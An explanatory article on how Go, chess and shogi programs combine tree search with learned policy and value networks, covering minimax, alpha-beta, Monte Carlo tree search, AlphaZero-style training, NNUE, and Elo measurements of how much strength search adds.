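# Tree search and learned evaluation in Go, chess and shogi programs, and whether a learned policy must search internally to match them

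## Game trees, policies and evaluators

Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) are two-player board games with no element of chance, in which both players can see the whole position. Computer programs now beat the best humans at all three. The strongest programs combine a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs an estimate of who will win, usually with a probability for each legal move. The tree search generates positions that could arise later in the game, scores them, and passes the scores back to the current position. The network plays well on its own, but the programs do not simply play the move it ranks first.

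Shogi resembles chess, but the board is larger (nine squares by nine), and a player can use a move to place a captured piece back on the board as their own. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board wins.

### The game tree

A game tree represents every way a game can continue from a given position. That position is the root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, the opponent's legal moves branch from there, and the tree continues until every branch ends in a finished game. The average number of legal moves per position is the branching factor. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives it as about 35 for chess, 92 for shogi and 250 for Go.

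Chess players count one turn by each side as a single move. In the arithmetic of game trees every turn is a move of its own, so "two moves deep" means one move and one reply. Multiplying the branching factor by itself gives the number of different lines of play:

| Game | Branching factor | Lines 2 moves deep | Lines 4 moves deep | Lines 6 moves deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 35 | 1,225 | 1.5 million | 1.8 billion |
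| Shogi | 92 | 8,464 | 72 million | 606 billion |
| Go | 250 | 62,500 | 3.9 billion | 244 trillion |

Within a few moves, these numbers exceed what any hardware can search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stockfish, a leading chess program, searches 70 million positions per second. At that speed it searches 4.2 billion positions in a minute, enough to cover every line six moves deep but not seven, which would take 64 billion.

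For whole games the totals lose all contact with practice. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, approximate the number of possible games as bᵈ, where b is the branching factor and d the length of a game, about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. That comes to roughly 10¹²³ for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. The mathematician Claude Shannon had made the same point when the field began. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, reckoned with 10¹²⁰ variations and a machine that calculates one of them per microsecond, and concluded that it would need over 10⁹⁰ years to find its first move. (The division actually gives about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.)

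Different lines often reach the same position, so there are far fewer positions than lines. Plaat gives about 10⁴⁷ positions for chess, 10⁷¹ for shogi and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, which are still too many to examine one by one. Shannon considered a "dictionary" with the correct move for every chess position and dismissed it as no more practical than searching every line. Checkers, with about 10¹⁸ positions, is small enough to solve, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved by computer that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

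### Minimax value

Go, chess and shogi have no chance or hidden information, so in principle every position has a minimax value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there on. In chess, that result is a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. Working backward from finished games gives the value of each earlier position. A position takes the highest value among the positions that can follow it if the first player is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is to move.

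The same rule is shorter if every value is from the viewpoint of the player to move. If the game is over at position s, its value v\*(s) is the final result. Otherwise, v\*(s) is the largest value of −v\*(s′) among the positions s′ that one legal move can reach. The minus sign is needed because one side's gain is the other side's loss.

Plaat works through a tree two moves deep, with three moves for the first player and three replies to each. The numbers in the tree are scores from the first player's point of view.

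| First player's move | Scores after the three replies | Value once the opponent picks the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The highest of the three values in the last column is 2, so the root is worth 2 and the right move is B. A and C can each lead to a 6, but only if the opponent blunders. The scores under C average 4, compared with 3 for both A and B, so a player who expected random replies would choose C and end up with 1 against a competent opponent.

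If the nine scores were the results of finished games, the answer would be exact. In chess, shogi and Go they almost never are, because the search has to stop before the game ends.

### Evaluators, policies and searchless play

A program that cannot search to the end of the game can stop early and evaluate the unfinished positions it has reached, or it can use patterns to choose the kind of move that tends to be good in similar positions.

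An evaluator is a function that takes a position and estimates the expected result of the game. Shannon wrote one by hand for chess. It gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated), adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then takes the difference between the two sides' scores. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

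Such a formula goes badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's, the formula counts White as a queen ahead. Shannon therefore wanted to apply it only to quiet positions, after a search had played out the captures. According to Plaat, search and evaluation depend on each other, because the evaluator misses tactics that only a search can uncover, and the tree is too large to search to the end without an evaluator.

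How much search a program needs depends on how good its evaluator is. The extreme case is Nim, a game of removing matches from piles, where a simple calculation on the pile sizes determines exactly who is winning. A program with that formula only needs to score the positions one move away and choose the best, and it will never lose a won game. An exact evaluator for chess would make deeper search unnecessary there too.

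A modern evaluator is usually a neural network, called a value network, trained on the outcomes of many games. In AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, it outputs a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). This number estimates how the game will end between players like those in the training games, rather than the minimax value, so it inherits any mistakes those players regularly make.

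A policy is a function that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 policy outputs, one for each combination of starting square and type of move. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. An evaluator reduces the depth of a search because its estimate replaces the subtree below the position where the search stops, while a policy reduces the breadth because the program can concentrate on moves with high probability (Silver et al., 2016).

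Either the policy or the evaluator can also choose moves by itself, which is called searchless play. The program either plays the policy's top-ranked move, or tries each legal move once, scores the resulting positions with the evaluator and plays the move with the best score. The first method needs one network evaluation per move, and the second needs about 35 in a typical chess position. In both, the network is in effect a compressed, imperfect version of Shannon's dictionary.

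A policy can play surprisingly well without search. Silver and colleagues matched one of their policy networks, with no search, against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulated games for every move. The network won 85% of the games, even though it sampled its moves from its output probabilities instead of always playing the top-ranked one. However, Pachi was only as strong as a decent amateur, so the result is better evidence of how weak Go programs were at the time than of how strong a policy can be without search.

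### Elo ratings

Comparisons of this kind call for a common measure, and the usual one is the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for rating players from their results against each other. A player's expected score is the average number of points per game, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The international chess federation reads it off a printed table, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* supplies a formula that comes close to the table:

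E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a player rated 200 points higher, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316 and E = 1/1.316, or 0.76, so that player should score about 76 points in 100 games. A 400-point rating lead gives E = 10/11, or ten points scored for each one conceded.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in a group of players would not change any prediction, so ratings from groups that have not played each other are not comparable. A program's rating also applies only to a particular amount of thinking time and particular hardware.

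Conversely, a score of 64 points from 100 games corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(64/36), almost exactly 100 rating points.

### From Shannon to AlphaZero

For half a century computer chess followed Shannon's plan, a search that scores the positions it ends on with a hand-written evaluator. Alan Turing designed a similar program around the same time as Shannon. He had no computer that could run it, so he carried out its instructions on paper, taking about half an hour per move. The standard method became alpha-beta search, which gives the same answer as full minimax but skips branches that cannot change the choice of move. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions per second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½. Twenty years later the best chess programs still had the same basic design, and so did the best shogi programs, which had only recently defeated human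 champions.

This approach failed in Go, which Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, attribute mainly to the lack of an evaluator that was both fast and reasonable. Counting material, which is useful for evaluating chess positions, helps very little in Go, where a stone may exert its influence a hundred moves after it is placed. Programs were far behind strong young players in exhibition matches. In the year of Deep Blue's victory, the program Handtalk needed a head start of 11 stones to win such a match, and by 2000 no program had won one with nine, the largest handicap in regular use.

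Bernd Brügmann had tried to do without an evaluator by playing out many random games from a position and rating each move by how often it won. His program had no tree, and it was weaker than its conventional rivals. Its random replies also left it open to the trap of move C in the example above. In 2006 researchers added a tree. The resulting method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), grows the tree one position at a time and mostly searches moves that have done well so far. Programs improved quickly and matched the best professionals on small boards, but Couëtoux and colleagues judged that, after seven years of work, they were still far weaker than the best humans on the full board.

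DeepMind's AlphaGo finally supplied the evaluator. Silver and colleagues trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, then improved a copy of it through games against its earlier versions. They trained a value network on one position from each of a new set of games that the improved copy played against itself, and used the networks in MCTS. On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

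AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. It started from random play and learned only by playing itself. At the end of that year, AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, it scored 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish in chess, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against the champion program Elmo in shogi. By the Elo formula, those are leads of about 100 and 400 points. The chess lead is smaller partly because frequent draws in high-level chess compress the scale. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

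So a better network had made do with a search almost 900 times slower. Could a still better one do without search? Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who worked on a replication of AlphaGo Zero, estimates that AlphaGo Zero's policy alone plays at the level of the top 1% of human players, while the full program is probably more than 1,000 Elo points above any human. A player rated 1,000 Elo points below an opponent can expect to score about three points in a thousand games. Why do the programs still need search when the network is so good? And if a network did match them without one, would it have to search internally, as was argued in 2019?

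## How a program searches with a learned network

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero choose each move by running hundreds or thousands of simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the search tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program evaluates that position with the network and adds the result to the record of every move along the way. After the last simulation, it plays the move that the most simulations went through. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's version, which ran 1,600 simulations per move during training, taking about 0.4 seconds.

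### One simulation

For each legal move a in each position of the tree, the program stores three numbers. The prior P(a) is the probability that the policy gives the move. The visit count n(a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, and Q(a) is their mean result.

A simulation uses these numbers to select its path. In every position it takes the move with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT ("predictor upper confidence bound for trees"):

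score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here N is the number of visits to the position itself, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Q(a) is higher for moves that have worked well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves the program has tried little relative to their prior. A move's first visit halves its bonus, and its second cuts it to a third of its original size. But every move's bonus also grows slowly as N rises, so the program eventually tries neglected moves again.

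*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates the balance with two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The rule never stops selecting the worse machine, but that machine's share of the plays shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so quadrupling N halves the share.

A move with no visits has no mean result yet, and programs differ in the value they give it. AlphaGo Zero sets Q to 0, the value of an even game. In a losing position, this makes every untried move look better than the ones already tried, so the search spreads its visits over many moves. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program that instead gives unvisited moves a starting value somewhat below the estimated value of the position they come from.

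When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. The policy output supplies the priors for the new position's moves, and the evaluator's output v becomes the result of the simulation. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the actual result instead of v.

The program then goes back along the path to the root. For each move on the path, it adds 1 to n(a) and moves the mean toward the new result, Q(a) ← Q(a) + (v − Q(a)) / n(a). The sign of v flips at every step, as in the minimax rule, because v is from the viewpoint of the player to move. The next simulation starts from the root with the updated numbers.

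This procedure does not play out random games, although the name "Monte Carlo" comes from them. The original AlphaGo still combined its value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts and relied on the network alone. Its search kept one random step, rotating or mirroring the board in one of eight ways before each evaluation. Plaat notes that AlphaZero does not use Go's symmetries at all.

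When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, which is usually also the move with the highest mean. The visit count is more reliable than the mean because one mistaken evaluation can give a move with a single visit a high mean, but a move collects many visits only if its score holds up as the search goes deeper. The program keeps the part of the tree below the move it plays and continues from there on its next turn.

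### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, with priors of 0.70 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C. The constant c is 1.5, N starts at 1 for the root's evaluation, and unvisited moves have Q = 0. All results are from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move.

Move A wins a pawn but allows a strong reply. The first simulation through A evaluates the position after the move. The network's evaluation there does not reflect the danger, so the simulation returns +0.2. Later simulations go one move deeper, reach the reply and return −0.8. Move B is solid, and simulations through it always return +0.4.

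| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.08 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.11 | A | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.13 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.15 | B | +0.4 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.17 | B | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.18 | B | +0.4 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A | −0.8 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.21 | B | +0.4 |

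In the second simulation, for instance, N is 2 and A has one visit, so A's score is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.70 × √2 / 2, or 0.94. The bad result then lowers A's mean to −0.3, and the search switches to B. By the seventh simulation, A's bonus has grown enough that the search tries A again, which confirms the refutation.

After eight simulations B has five visits and A has three. The program plays B, while the network alone would have played A.

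A's mean is still −0.47, although the refutation makes the move worth −0.8, because the average includes the first, mistaken +0.2. Minimax would have replaced the old value at once, but in MCTS the mean approaches −0.8 only as later visits outweigh the early ones. C has no visits yet, and if the results continued in the same way, it would get its first on the 40th simulation. A low prior therefore delays a move without ruling it out, since a search normally runs far more than 40 simulations.

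### Training the network on its own searches

AlphaGo Zero starts with random network weights and trains on games it plays against itself. It runs a full search for every move and records, for each position, the share of visits that each move received and who won the game. It then adjusts the network so that the policy comes closer to the visit shares and the evaluator closer to the result. The improved network guides the searches in the next batch of games.

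For a single position, the quantity to minimize is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v the evaluator's estimate, π(a) the share of visits that move a received, and p(a) the policy's probability for it. In the example above, the policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the search gives it targets of 0.375, 0.625 and 0. The middle term starts at 1.00 and would fall to 0.66, the lowest value it can take, if the network learned to reproduce the visit shares exactly. This is distillation, with the search as the teacher. The next time a similar position comes up, B starts with a much higher prior, and the search can spend its simulations on what happens after B.

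Self-play has to include some moves other than those the program rates best, or its mistaken estimates of them would never be corrected. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes the priors at the root with 25% random noise. For the first 30 moves of a game, it also picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so in the example it would still play A three times in eight.

In the first run that Silver and colleagues report, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. The same researchers trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves (54% against 49%), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Training on the program's own searches therefore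 produced a stronger player than training on the games of strong humans. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

The policy's training target is much better than the evaluator's. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) points out that the policy learns from a whole distribution over moves for every turn, while the evaluator learns from one win or loss for an entire game, with no indication of which of some 200 moves was responsible. Wu's program KataGo also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end, so its training signal directly identifies the stones it wrongly predicted would survive. Wu estimated that, with this and other changes, KataGo needed about a fifth of the self-play computation of Leela Zero, an open-source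 copy of AlphaGo Zero, to reach roughly professional strength. Reducing computation mattered because AlphaZero's main run had used about 41 years of processor time on Google's specialized TPU chips.

By 2026 a single machine was enough to train a strong chess program. Braun trained one from random weights in two and a half days on eight GPUs, with 3.25 million games and an estimated 100 billion simulations. A search that mostly repeats the network's first preference uses computing time but adds little to training, so Braun's training more often samples positions where the search changed the probabilities a lot. But if searches are too deep, the program finishes too few games. Braun settled on 300 simulations per move early in training, rising to 800.

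### What the visit counts approximate

DeepMind's researchers designed the PUCT rule by hand, and for some years nobody had a full account of why its visit counts make such good training targets. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found one. They showed that the visit shares approximate the solution of an optimization problem, which is to find the probabilities y(a) that maximize

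Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ Σ P(a) log( P(a) / y(a) )

The first sum is the expected result of a player who picks moves with probabilities y, if the search's estimates Q are right. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the priors and y, which is zero when the two are the same and increases as they differ more. The problem is therefore to maximize the expected result minus a penalty for departing from the network's policy.

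The weight of the penalty is λ = c√N / (k + N), where k is the number of legal moves and N now counts simulations. The weight shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the solution stays near the priors after a few simulations and puts almost all the probability on the move with the highest Q after many.

Adding a little probability to move a raises the objective at a rate of Q(a) + λP(a)/y(a). If y(a) is a's share of the visits, this is the PUCT score, apart from small constants that prevent division by zero. MCTS always visits the move with the highest score, so each new visit goes where it raises the objective the most. At the optimum, as Frankston and Howard explain, all the scores are equal, because otherwise shifting probability from a low-scoring move to a high-scoring one would raise the objective. In the seventh row of the table above, A and B are close to that point, with scores of 0.63 and 0.60.

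The exact solution is y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. After eight simulations in the example, this gives B about 70%, A 27% and C just under 4%, compared with visit shares of 62.5%, 37.5% and 0.

Grill and colleagues argue that such gaps hurt performance when simulations are few. Visit shares change slowly after a discovery because the program must first accumulate new visits. They are also coarse, since eight simulations can only produce eighths, and an unvisited move gets a target of zero, however plausible it is. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, no share would be off by more than (k − 1) / (k + N), where k is the number of legal moves and N the number of simulations. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, this limit is 4 percentage points after 800 simulations but 40 points after 50. Grill and colleagues therefore replaced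 the visit counts with the exact solution, and their version reliably outperformed the original on Atari video games and continuous control tasks, with the biggest advantage when simulations were few.

Frankston and Howard went further and dropped PUCT altogether. Their program divides the simulations among the moves in proportion to the priors, repeats this in each new position, and then computes the exact solution at every position from the leaves up to the root. Its disadvantage is that it never redirects simulations toward moves that turn out well. But because the whole tree is determined in advance, the program can send all positions at the same depth to the GPU together. Searching one Othello position with 2,048 simulations took 14 milliseconds instead of 790. In Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes, networks trained this way matched those trained with ordinary MCTS in about a third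 of the time. All three games are much smaller than chess, so the method may compare differently with MCTS there.

They also show that a program must revise its later decisions before judging earlier ones. In a small one-player example, going left ends the game with a score of 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. If the program's policy treats those two options as equally likely, it values going right at their average, −0.5, and goes left. If it first improves its policy for the second choice, it values going right at 1.98 and goes right.

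### Search as policy improvement

In reinforcement learning, a policy improvement operator is any procedure that takes a policy and returns one that does at least as well from every position. AlphaZero uses its search as one and trains by applying it repeatedly. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) states that the improvement is guaranteed if the program knows the exact value of each move under the current policy, but that with a neural network's estimates, a policy can score better in the search and still play worse.

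*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) examines how a player can best improve its policy by changing it in a limited set of positions and keeping the old policy elsewhere. The paper proves that, if play that leaves the set can never return to it, finding the best change is the same as solving a smaller decision problem made up of those positions, with the old policy's expected results standing in for everything outside. If play can return, solving the smaller problem still does at least as well as looking one move ahead and then following the old policy. A search tree with an evaluator at its leaves closely fits the description of this smaller problem. On this account, a search is worth more than scoring each legal move once because it lets the program reconsider more decisions.

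These theorems also assume correct values, so Oren and colleagues derive an update rule that gives a move's estimate less weight the more uncertain it is. The rule improved aggregate performance in tests that included a later variant of AlphaZero playing chess and nine-by-nine Go.

Their theory also covers programs that are not given the rules. AlphaZero needs a simulator to generate the position after each move. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, trains a network to predict what follows each move and searches among the predictions. The search algorithm is essentially AlphaZero's, and Grill and colleagues credit MuZero with state-of-the-art results on Atari games, where a program has no rules to search with. MuZero's network stores what it has learned about where moves lead in its weights, but programmers still wrote the loop that selects moves, expands the tree and backs up the results.

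### Alpha-beta search with a small network

The older design for chess and shogi, alpha-beta search, now uses neural networks too. The earlier minimax example shows how alpha-beta saves work. Move A led to scores of 6, 1 and 2, move B to 3, 4 and 2, and move C to 1, 6 and 5. After working through A and B, the program can guarantee a score of 2 by playing B. It then checks the first reply to C, which scores 1. The opponent can therefore hold C to 1 or less, so C cannot be better than B, and the program skips the other two replies.

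This saves two evaluations out of nine. If the program had started with B and always looked at the opponent's best reply to the other moves first, it would have needed only five. The saving grows quickly with depth. With perfect ordering, searching six moves deep in chess takes about 86,000 evaluations instead of 1.8 billion. Real programs cannot order moves perfectly, but they come close enough to search far deeper than plain minimax. They also cut short many branches that only look unpromising. This lets them search deeper still, but they are no longer guaranteed to find the minimax move.

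A search like this needs an evaluator that it can run millions of times per second, and a network like AlphaZero's is too slow. Yu Nasu published a solution for shogi in 2018, the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. Its input is essentially a list of which piece stands on which square. The first layer contains most of the weights and only adds up one set of numbers for each entry in the list. Since a move usually changes only a few entries, the program subtracts the numbers for the old entries, adds those for the new ones, and recomputes only the small layers that follow. An ordinary processor can do this without a GPU.

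Stockfish used a hand-written evaluator when it played AlphaZero in 2017. It adopted NNUE in 2020, in time for the 19th season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), according to *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*. A year later, its developers reported that Stockfish 14 was at least 400 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 7, a top program of 2016.

Stockfish searches many positions quickly, while AlphaZero's design does more computation on each of far fewer positions. On the most powerful hardware available in 2026, Stockfish can search more than 500 million chess positions per second. AlphaZero searched far fewer than Stockfish in chess, and fewer still in shogi (40,000 per second) and Go (16,000). The programmers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, have made the network do even more computation per position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and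 colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 191 million parameters that takes 7.6 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate one position. The full program gained over 100 Elo points when this network replaced an older one of similar size, so a better evaluator can still help this design more than a faster one.

Alpha-beta passes a single score up the tree, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. MCTS averages many scores, which reduces the effect of a mistake but also the effect of a refutation, as happened with move A in the example.

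The designs are connected because the small network learns from the large one. For version 19, released in 2026, Stockfish's developers trained the evaluator on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. They measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. Much of what Leela's network has learned from MCTS self-play therefore ends up in an alpha-beta program, in a form fast enough to run at every position.

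### Which designs lead in 2026

In chess, alpha-beta with NNUE is slightly ahead. TCEC decides its main title each season in a 100-game final, and Stockfish has won the last twelve. The table gives the scores of the six most recent finals, taken from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, and the rating lead each score implies under the Elo formula.

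| Season | Dates | Runner-up | Stockfish's points out of 100 | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Feb–Apr 2023 | Leela | 52 | 14 |
| 25 | Aug–Oct 2023 | Leela | 52 | 14 |
| 26 | May–Jun 2024 | Leela | 57 | 49 |
| 27 | Oct 2024–Jan 2025 | Leela | 58.5 | 60 |
| 28 | Jun–Sep 2025 | Leela | 57.5 | 53 |
| 29 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Reckless | 59 | 63 |

Reckless, a relative newcomer, took Leela's place in the season 29 final. Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in that season's top division, but Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, disregards this because the two played so few games. Leela has also won shorter TCEC events. Monroe and colleagues list the knockout Cup 11, where it beat Stockfish in the final, and the Swiss 6 and Swiss 7 tournaments, all with versions of their network. A lead of 50 or 60 points over 100 games is solid evidence that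 Stockfish is stronger under TCEC's conditions. It is weaker evidence about which design is better, because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on GPUs, and there is no neutral way to give them equal hardware.

It is less clear which kind of search is better in shogi, where programs of both kinds compete at the top. The 36th World Computer Shogi Championship took place in Kawasaki in May 2026 with 55 entrants. According to Hiru News' *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*, the winner was Hisui, which had never entered before. AI News NQ Analysis' *HEROZ Shogi AI 'Hyocho' Wins 36th World Computer Shogi Championship* (2026) calls the winner Hyocho and names its programmer as Yuhei Omori, an engineer at HEROZ. Third place went to dlshogi, which combines a large network with MCTS. The final was a round robin of only eight programs, and the side that moved first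 won 83.9% of the time. With so few games and such an advantage for one side, the order of finish is weak evidence about which kind of search is better.

In Go, where alpha-beta search never succeeded, programs still use AlphaZero's design. KataGo, the best-known open-source program, has been training with the help of volunteers since November 2020 and has collected more than 106 million games. In August 2026 its developers switched self-play to transformer networks, which, according to its project page, are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks.

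Since 2022, KataGo has searched a graph rather than a strict tree, so different orders of moves that lead to the same position share one entry and one set of statistics. It has never depended on random playouts. Monte Carlo tree search has therefore turned out to need neither random playouts nor a strict tree, but KataGo, like Stockfish and Leela, still picks its moves by generating future positions and evaluating them.

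## How much strength search adds, and why

Researchers have measured what search contributes by comparing the ratings of the same network playing with and without it. Search adds several hundred Elo points in chess and well over 1,000 in Go, even though the network alone picks a sensible move in almost every position.

### One network with and without search

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with and without search after a second, longer training run of about 40 days and 29 million games, using a network twice as deep as the first. They held a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move. The raw network competed separately, always choosing the move with the highest probability.

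| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The search adds 2,130 Elo points here. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about five games in a million against the full program, which is too few to check by playing. The Elo gap comes from chaining results between programs closer in strength, so it means little more than that the network would practically never win. The search was also large. The first training run did 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. At that speed, five seconds would allow 20,000, although the deeper network was probably slower.

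The network was still strong without search. Its rating was only 89 Elo points below that of AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 GPUs. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 37% for the network.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives a rougher estimate for KataGo, rating its network without search at about 2,738 on the goratings.org scale for professional players, the level of a weak professional. The estimate starts from another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and assumes that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. It then works down through an older KataGo network, partly using a direct match in which the newer network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the older one with 1,600 simulations per move. As a cross-check, slightly weaker versions that played without search on a public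 Go server ranked alongside top-100 European players.

Searching with eight simulations per move raised KataGo's rating by about 325 points. With 512 simulations, the gain was 1,762 points, which brought the rating to 4,500, more than 600 points above the top-ranked human. KataGo became superhuman at around 128 simulations, a very small search for these programs.

The gain was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of simulations. Ratings that the same paper collects for other Go programs allow a comparison of the rates:

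| Program | Simulations per move | Elo gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | 8 to 512 | 1,437 | 800 |
| AlphaZero | 800 to 16,000 | 1,040 | 800 |
| Pachi | 10,000 to 100,000 | 638 | 640 |
| KataGo, older network | 1,600 to 80,000 | 834 (extrapolated) | 490 |

Over the range tested, KataGo's stronger networks gained about as much from extra simulations as its weaker ones, so a better network did not make search less useful.

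In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela. One version chose moves using the policy alone, another used the evaluator alone, and the third used search with 400 simulations. Each pair of players met 400 times from a range of standard openings, and the ratings have margins of error of 16 to 25 points.

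| Network | Policy alone | Evaluator alone | 400 simulations | Policy's expected score against the search | Evaluator's expected score against the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The evaluator beats the policy in both programs, by 215 and 126 points. It has the advantage of using about 30 network evaluations per move instead of one, and of evaluating the position after each possible move, which the policy has to predict. Leela's newer and larger network, using only its evaluator, comes within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so better training nearly made up for the older program's search. But 400 simulations still added 440 points to Leela's evaluator, almost as much as the 478 they added to AlphaZero's.

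Ratings from a tournament among closely related programs may exaggerate such gaps. Ruoss and colleagues also ran Leela's three versions against other bots on the chess site Lichess, where they were rated 2,224, 2,318 and 2,620. The version with search was therefore 396 and 302 points ahead of the other two, and these gains are about 30% smaller than in the tournament. On the other hand, it used only 400 simulations, very few for a program like AlphaZero, which can run that many in a few thousandths of a second on the hardware it used against Stockfish.

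All these networks learned from games in which a search chose the moves, so they may depend on search because they were trained with it. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant test in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They trained small networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts the policy directly from the results of games, without search. Then they froze the networks, added a search, and played each network with search against the same network without it. The search algorithms were relatives of MCTS that a language model had written and gradually improved. The table gives the searching player's average score over five such algorithms in the eight board games tested.

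| Game | 100 simulations | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 96.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Hex, 13×13 | 81.1% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Shogi | 59.6% | 81.3% | 98.9% |
| Othello | 47.7% | 86.6% | 87.5% |
| Go, 13×13 | 83.1% | 63.0% | 77.8% |
| Go, 9×9 | 77.6% | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| Checkers | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Chess | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

So search can greatly strengthen a network that has never trained with it. The shogi score at 1,600 simulations corresponds to a lead of about 780 Elo points. But the players were weak. In shogi, the network with search scored no points against the engine YaneuraOu, even when YaneuraOu was limited to looking one move ahead. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much a top shogi program gains from search.

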